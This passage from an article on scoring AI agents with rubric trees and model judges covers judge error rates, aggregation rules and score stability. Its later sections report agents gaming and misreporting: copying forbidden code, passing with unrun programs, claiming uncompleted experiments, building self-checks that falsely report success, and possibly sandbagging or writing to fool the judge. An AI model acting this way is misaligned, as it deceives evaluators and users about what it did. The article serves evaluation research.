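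| Weighted average | 45.8% | 52.1% | 90.0% |
| Weighted average with dependencies | 39.6% | 52.1% | 40.0% |
| Method as a blocker, cap of 60% | 45.8% | 52.1% | 60.0% |
| Method mandatory, as in *Bank-World* | 0% | 52.1% | 0% |
| Method critical, as in *Mind2Web 2* | 0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| At least 90% of all leaves | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Every leaf | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Partial credit is best for measuring progress or comparing agents that rarely finish a task. It also makes sense when a user could benefit from part of the work, as with four of the five pieces of furniture. For work done in stages, dependencies make partial credit more realistic by denying credit for steps that build on earlier mistakes.

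Gates are useful when the evaluator can name a condition without which the rest of the work has no value, such as reporting results honestly or staying within the limits of a penetration test. There should be few of them, because a single verdict on a gate can decide the score. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* uses them in only 14 of its 100 tasks. A cap is usually better for a serious fault that someone could repair.

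An all-or-nothing rule shows how often an agent's work is ready to use without corrections. The rule only works if every leaf is necessary, and it magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. If some requirements are desirable but not essential, the evaluator can leave them out of the pass rule or allow a limited number of violations.

Evaluators also have to decide how to treat repeated attempts. OpenAI Deep Research solved an average of 28% of the tasks in *Mind2Web 2* per attempt, but solved 40% at least once in three attempts. The higher figure is relevant only if the user can recognise the successful attempt. Someone who runs an agent unsupervised needs to know how many tasks it solves on every attempt. On 80 of the 100 tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, no model earned full credit in all five runs.

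Many benchmarks report both partial credit and full success because each measure misses information that the other provides. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several websites, uses the same aggregation rule as *Mind2Web 2* and reports the same two results. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, four models had nearly the same success rates, earning full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs. Their partial credit differs more. Gemini 3.8 Flash averages 40.0%, well above the others, and the weakest of the four averages 32.2%. In MBABench-2.0, the average score alone would be misleading, because Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 90.1 out of 100 in Claude Code, but no agent passed more than 16% of the tasks.

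## How judging errors and gaming affect the final score

A judge that gets 90% of its verdicts right can produce a score that is almost exactly correct or far too high. The size of the error depends on how many requirements the submission really meets, the weights, and the rule that combines the verdicts. Agents can also raise the error rate by producing work that only appears to meet a requirement.

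### From error rates to an expected score

The true score, S, is the one a submission would get if every verdict were correct. The false-fail rate is the share of met requirements that the judge fails, and the false-pass rate is the share of unmet requirements that it passes. If both rates are the same for every leaf, the judge's score will on average be

measured score = S × (1 − false-fail rate) + (1 − S) × false-pass rate

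The table shows the result when both rates are 10%.

| True score | Credit for met requirements | Credit for unmet requirements | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 9.5% | 14% |
| 20% | 18% | 8% | 26% |
| 50% | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| 80% | 72% | 2% | 74% |
| 100% | 90% | 0% | 90% |

Weak agents gain the most because they leave the most requirements unmet, and the judge can pass any of these by mistake. Two thirds of the weakest agent's 14% score is credit for requirements it didn't meet. The gap between the agents with true scores of 5% and 80% shrinks from 75 points to 60. The formula multiplies every gap by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, so agents keep their order as long as that sum is below 1 and the judge's error rates are the same for all of them.

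False passes and false fails cancel out on average when the true score equals the false-pass rate divided by the sum of the two error rates. The spreadsheet judge that Poeltl and colleagues tested had a false-fail rate of 1.8% and a false-pass rate of 11.1%, so its errors cancel out at a true score of 86%. A workbook that actually met 80% of the criteria would score about 81% on average, while one that met 50% would score about 55%, so the judge's leniency matters mainly for poor workbooks.

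An evaluator could also invert the formula to estimate the true score from the measured one, but only with error rates from similar submissions. In the test by Starace and colleagues, the PaperBench judge got 17% of the verdicts wrong. If it had also passed 17% of the unmet requirements in the main experiment, no agent could have averaged less than 17%. Five of the six agents averaged less than that, and the weakest scored 2.6%. The judge's false-pass rate for the weakest agent can't have been much above 2.6%, and a correction that used 17% would give that agent a negative estimated score. The weakest submissions probably contained so little relevant code that the judge could easily see what was missing.

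### Errors that cancel out in DevAI

Zhuge and colleagues report enough figures to estimate both error rates for each of their three developer agents. The table gives these estimates for the agent judge when it had access to only the files.

| Developer agent | Requirements met, humans | Requirements met, judge | Wrong verdicts | False-fail rate | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 22.1% | 25.4% | 11.5% | 19% | 9% |
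| GPT-Pilot | 44.8% | 53.0% | 16.1% | 9% | 22% |
| OpenHands | 42.9% | 42.6% | 9.6% | 11% | 8% |

The judge shift for OpenHands was only 0.27 points because about 17 false passes and 18 false fails almost cancelled out. This was partly luck, because at these error rates the two kinds of error balance when the true score is about 41%, and OpenHands was close to that. At the same rates, a true score of 10% would be measured as 16%, and a true score of 90% as 80%.

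A judge that is more lenient with one agent than another can distort the gap between their scores. GPT-Pilot met only 1.9 percentage points more of the requirements than OpenHands, but the judge put it 10.4 points ahead after wrongly passing 22% of the requirements that GPT-Pilot had not met. GPT-Pilot saved an average of 273 lines of code per task, compared with 97 for OpenHands and 11 for MetaGPT, so the judge may have had more plausible material to accept. When the judge also had the trajectories, it put GPT-Pilot 3.0 points ahead.

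### Heavy leaves make a score less stable

The formula gives an average, and a single grading can be well above or below it. Suppose the judge has a 10% chance of getting each leaf wrong, independently of the others. The spread (standard deviation) of the score's error is then

√(0.1 × 0.9 × sum of the squared effective weights)

In the invented tree, the squared weights add up to

4 × 0.125² + 16 × 0.0104² + 0.333² = 0.175

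The inverse of this sum, 5.7, is the *effective number of leaves*. The tree has 21 leaves, but its score varies as much as it would with 5.7 equally weighted leaves. The spread is 12.6 points, compared with 6.5 points if all 21 leaves had equal weights.

Most of the instability comes from the result leaf, which has a third of the weight. One false pass there would raise the first agent's score from 45.8% to 79.2%, while an error on an experiment leaf moves the score by only one point. If a person checked just the result leaf and always got it right, the spread would fall to 7.6 points. Evaluators with little time for manual checks should therefore start with the heaviest leaves.

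Scores from large trees are more stable. With 416 equally weighted leaves, about the PaperBench average, the spread would be 1.5 points. The real spread must be larger, because the weights are uneven and errors on the same submission are often related.

### Errors that leaves share

When the judge misses an important file, its errors on all the leaves about that file come from the same mistake, so they don't average out.

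In the most extreme case, the judge is either right about every leaf in a branch or wrong about every one. The invented tree then behaves as if it had one leaf per branch, with weights of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. Its effective number of leaves falls to 2.6, and the spread rises to 18.7 points. Splitting the branches into more leaves would not reduce the spread.

A judge can also repeat a mistake across tasks that share criteria. MBABench-2.0 uses one list of criteria for all 101 of its tasks, so a judge that misunderstands a criterion may make the same error in every task where it applies. In PaperBench, every paper has its own tree, so misreading a leaf usually affects only one paper. However, the shared list in MBABench-2.0 let Poeltl and colleagues test the judge on each criterion separately.

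### Why an all-pass rule magnifies errors

Under a rule that requires every leaf to pass, a single false fail is enough to reject a flawless submission. If the judge is right 99% of the time on each of 100 leaves, and its errors are independent, a flawless submission passes with a probability of

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%

The judge would have to be right 99.9% of the time for a submission that meets all 100 requirements to have a 90% chance of passing. A submission that fails one requirement passes only if the judge wrongly passes that leaf and makes no mistake on the other 99. With a judge that is 99% accurate, this happens about 0.4% of the time.

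With short lists and many near misses, however, the rule can accept too many submissions. Suppose each task has seven requirements and the judge has a 10% chance of being wrong about each one. A flawless submission passes 48% of the time, and one with a single unmet requirement passes 5% of the time. If an agent has one flawless submission and 20 near misses, the judge will accept about 1.5 of them on average, and about two thirds of those will be near misses. Something like this may have happened in DevAI, where the agent judge found that GPT-Pilot had solved three tasks and the human judges found that it had solved only one.

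### Grading the same work again

Language models can give different verdicts on the same work, so several teams have repeated the grading to measure how much the scores change. Poeltl and colleagues graded 90 workbooks three times each. The judge gave the same verdict in all three runs for 90.0% of the criteria, and the spread between repeated scores for the same workbook was 3.0 points out of 100.

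A spread of 3.0 points makes a single workbook's score rather imprecise. In an average over 101 tasks, however, random variation of this size contributes only about 0.3 points. Given the judge's error rate of 3.6%, the 3.0-point spread also suggests that the workbook's 105 to 126 criteria behave like about 39 equal and independent ones. This estimate is rough because fixed rules decide some of the criteria, and those results never vary.

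Lee and colleagues had two judges grade the same 52 submissions to *Into the Unknown* four times each. The table shows how often all four runs agreed.

| What the four runs had to agree on | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of one requirement for the research direction | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| Rating of one integrity requirement | 87.6% | 92.7% |
| Whether the submission passes on integrity | 86.5% | 69.2% |
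| Overall grade of the submission | 86.5% | 57.7% |

Claude Opus 5.5's verdicts were more consistent than GPT-6 Astra's on single requirements but less consistent on whole submissions. A submission passes only if it meets every integrity requirement, so if it clearly fails three, a changed verdict on a fourth makes no difference. Lee and colleagues suggest that GPT-6 Astra's verdicts varied mostly on submissions that would have failed anyway, whereas Claude Opus 5.5's varied more often on the requirement that decided the outcome.

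The researchers made GPT-6 Astra their standard judge and combined its four runs, passing a requirement only if at least three runs pass it. If the judge errs 10% of the time, independently in each run, this rule lowers the false-fail rate to 5.2% and the false-pass rate to 0.4%. Each submission has about 18 integrity requirements, so the chance that a flawless submission passes them all would rise from 15% to 38%.

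This calculation is optimistic because a judge that misreads a requirement will often misread it every time. Rao and Callison-Burch found that repetition had small or negative effects, which suggests that such errors are common. Consistency also doesn't show that a judge is accurate, since a judge that marked every requirement as failed would be perfectly consistent.

### Replacing the judge

Poeltl and colleagues also tried a stronger and more expensive judge, Claude Fable 5.1, on all 303 attempts by three agents. In 60% of its disagreements with the standard judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 was the one that flagged a violation. It scored the attempts 1.91 points lower on average, but the ranking of the three agents did not change.

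The researchers checked whether a judge favours agents built on models from its own company. One of the three agents ran on Fable 5.1 and another on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Fable agent trailed by 11.28 points under the OpenAI judge and by 11.58 under the Fable judge, so there was no sign that the Fable judge favoured the Fable agent.

Changing the judge had a much larger effect on *Into the Unknown*. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 *Into the Unknown* submissions with the original instructions and requirements. The new judge and the official judge agreed on 82.3% of the requirements. On integrity, the official judge passed six submissions and the new judge passed 12, including seven that the official judge had failed. The new judge also failed one that the official judge had passed.

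| Company behind the agent | Submissions | Integrity requirements failed, official judge | Integrity requirements failed, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Makers of open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges ranked the three groups in the same order. The second judge's failure rate on the integrity requirements was only 5.4 percentage points lower on average, but this doubled the number of submissions that passed, because a submission must pass every one of those requirements.

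The second judge was most lenient towards agents from Anthropic, its own developer. That could be favouritism, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The two judges also ran in different software with different access to files, so the model may not fully explain the difference between the judges. No experts settled the disagreements, so the study doesn't show which judge was more accurate.

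Rerunning the official judge would not have revealed how much the integrity decision depends on the choice of judge. The official judge's decision changed between runs for only 11 of the 135 submissions (8%), while the two judges disagreed on eight of the 30 regraded submissions (27%).

### When a verdict is missing

Sometimes the call to the judge fails through no fault of the agent, for example because the service is overloaded, and the leaf gets no verdict. *SaaSBench*, where agents build business web applications, then removes the leaf's points from both the points earned and the points available, and records how many it removed. If the application fails a check that later ones depend on, the benchmark skips the later checks. The agent is responsible for these missing verdicts. Their points stay in the total available, and the agent earns none of them.

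Dropping a leaf because its judging call failed can change the score a lot, as it can when the judge is undecided. If the call for the result leaf fails in the invented tree, the first agent's score rises from 45.8% to 68.8%, because the agent didn't match the result and that leaf no longer counts. If the agent had matched the result, its score would fall from 79.2% to 68.8%. Dropping leaves is fair on average only if calls fail at random. Calls that fail because a submission is too long would affect some agents more than others.

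The effect is limited in *SaaSBench* because a model judges only about 7% of the checks, and the benchmark also reports a score without them. PaperBench uses its judge for nearly every leaf, so it has no such fallback. For a large tree, the evaluator should at least retry the failed calls and publish how many leaves still have no verdict.

### Passing a leaf without doing the work

Gaming means earning credit for a requirement without fulfilling its purpose. It affects the score in the same way whether or not the agent intends to deceive anyone.

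Code is the easiest way to earn credit in PaperBench, because an agent can pass Code Development leaves with a program it never ran. PaperBench Code-Dev doesn't rerun submissions, so a program that crashes immediately could get full marks if the code looks correct. In a 36-hour test, o1's score on the full benchmark mostly stopped rising after the first hour. Starace and colleagues think o1 wrote a lot of code quickly and then failed to improve it.

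Agents can also copy the original code, which is online for almost all the papers. A search of the logs exposed 10 PaperBench runs that used forbidden sources, and the researchers gave those runs a score of zero. The search would miss a copy of the code at an unlisted address, and it can't detect code that a model remembers from its training. Starace and colleagues thought remembered code was unlikely to affect the models of early 2025, but they expected that it might become a problem for later ones.

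Reported numbers are another weak point. Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced numerical claims in papers from *Into the Unknown* back to the agents' files and found 53 without proper support. In 47 of these cases, the number was in the files but measured something else. For instance, an agent reported the baseline's result as its own method's, or a single run's result as the average of three. Checking only that a number appears somewhere in the files would therefore miss about nine in ten of these unsupported claims.

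A language model that saw the same evidence as the human annotators did better but still accepted 19 of the 53. The researchers also wrote a program that compares the words around each number with the labels in the results files. It accepted only seven, but it confirmed just half of the properly supported numbers, so a claim it can't confirm may well be true. Writers can make such errors easier to catch by naming in the leaf the experiment, measure and run that the number must come from.

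A judge may also check too few numbers to notice a problem. The rubrics in this benchmark have only about 2.4 requirements per submission that check whether numbers match the records. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had similar integrity scores, but the program could confirm only 14% of Claude's numbers, compared with 63% of GPT's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that Claude's main figures were right and many of its other figures were harder to trace, though they have not labelled enough of its claims to be sure.

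Some work meets a requirement without serving its purpose. Good spreadsheets contain checks that warn of implausible figures, but Poeltl and colleagues found many useless checks. In one workbook, the agent set each forecast to the average of the past five years and then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which an average always does. In another, the overall warning indicator counted only cells that showed "FAIL", so it still showed "OK" when a check produced an error message. Both workbooks would pass a leaf that requires only that checks be present.

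An agent that deliberately wrote for the judge could do more damage. Suppose it meets 20% of the requirements and presents the rest so convincingly that the judge passes 40% of them. If the false-fail rate is 10%, it will score

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50%

An honest agent that meets 50% of the requirements, graded with both error rates at 10%, gets the same score.

Starace and colleagues could not rule out loopholes in their trees and called for tests with submissions designed to mislead the judge. They also mentioned the opposite risk, that an agent might do badly on purpose to hide its abilities. The PaperBench judge can see a submission's documentation for every type of leaf, so an agent's description of its own work could influence any verdict. A simple test would be to rewrite only the comments and documentation in submissions that people have already graded, then run the judge on them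 again. If an unmet requirement now passes, either the new presentation influenced the judge or the verdict would have changed in a repeat run anyway.

### Hidden and disclosed requirements

PaperBench hides the tree from agents so that they can't tailor their work to it. But OpenAI has published the benchmark, so newer models may have seen the trees in training. OpenAI keeps a set of papers that it hasn't released, which would be a better test of such models.

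Hiding requirements can be unfair if an agent has no way to guess them. As a compromise, MBABench-2.0 hides its 129 criteria from agents but gives them a short guide to the expected conventions, similar to a finance firm's internal style guide. Agents can learn from it how to format negative numbers, for example, without knowing exactly what the judge will check.

*Into the Unknown* tells agents every condition in advance, yet according to the judge, 68 of the 135 papers claimed work that the agents had not completed. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found that in 58, the agent had been too lenient when checking its own work. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the list it used to launch them. It then built its completion check from the same list, so the check reported that all 41 runs were complete.

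The judge caught these failures, but a trick that fooled it would not appear in the counts, so the counts don't show that disclosure is harmless. An agent trained on many disclosed rubrics might also learn what satisfies the judge. To measure the effect of disclosure, an evaluator would have to give the same agents the same tasks with and without disclosing the requirements, and have people grade both sets of work.

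It seems clearly right to tell the agent the conditions of honest conduct, because an agent that avoids inventing results only because it knows the rule has still done what the evaluator wanted. Hiding technical details also tests whether the agent can work out from the paper what matters.

### Which PaperBench scores can be compared

A PaperBench score means little unless you know the benchmark version, the papers used, the judge and the agent's setup. The table gives some of the original 2025 results, with o3-mini as the judge. These results don't show what agents could do in late 2026.

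| Who attempted the replication | Version | Papers | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Full | 20 | Could stop early | 21.0% |
| o1 | Full | 20 | Could stop early | 13.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Full | 20 | Had to use all its time | 16.1% |
| o1 | Full | 20 | Had to use all its time | 24.4% |
| o1 | Code-Dev | 20 | Had to use all its time | 43.4% |
| People | Full | 3 | Best of three attempts, 48 hours | 41.4% |

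The 43.4% score for o1 covers only code, so the last two rows don't show that it overtook people. On the full benchmark, o1 scored 26.6% on the same three papers as the people.

The first four rows share the same version, papers and judge, but Claude led when agents could stop early and o1 led when they couldn't, so the results don't settle which model was better. The setup without early stopping also used different instructions, which Starace and colleagues think suited OpenAI's models better.

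They also fitted a line to o1's results that predicts the full score as 0.45 times the Code-Dev score plus 5 points. For a Code-Dev score of 43.4%, it predicts a full score of 24.5%, almost exactly the real average. The prediction is poor for a single paper because the correlation is weak, and there is no reason to expect the line to fit another model.

*PAPERBENCHX* is a separate benchmark, so its scores can't extend this table.

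Scores from a new judge also can't be compared directly with older results. Starace and colleagues expect judges to improve, making scores more reliable. But if a 2026 model scores higher with a 2026 judge than o1 did with o3-mini, part of the difference may come from the judge. The published margins of error, such as 0.8 points for Claude's 21.0%, don't account for this because they reflect only the variation between attempts graded by the same judge. An evaluator who has kept the old submissions can regrade them with the new judge, which costs much less than running the old agents again.
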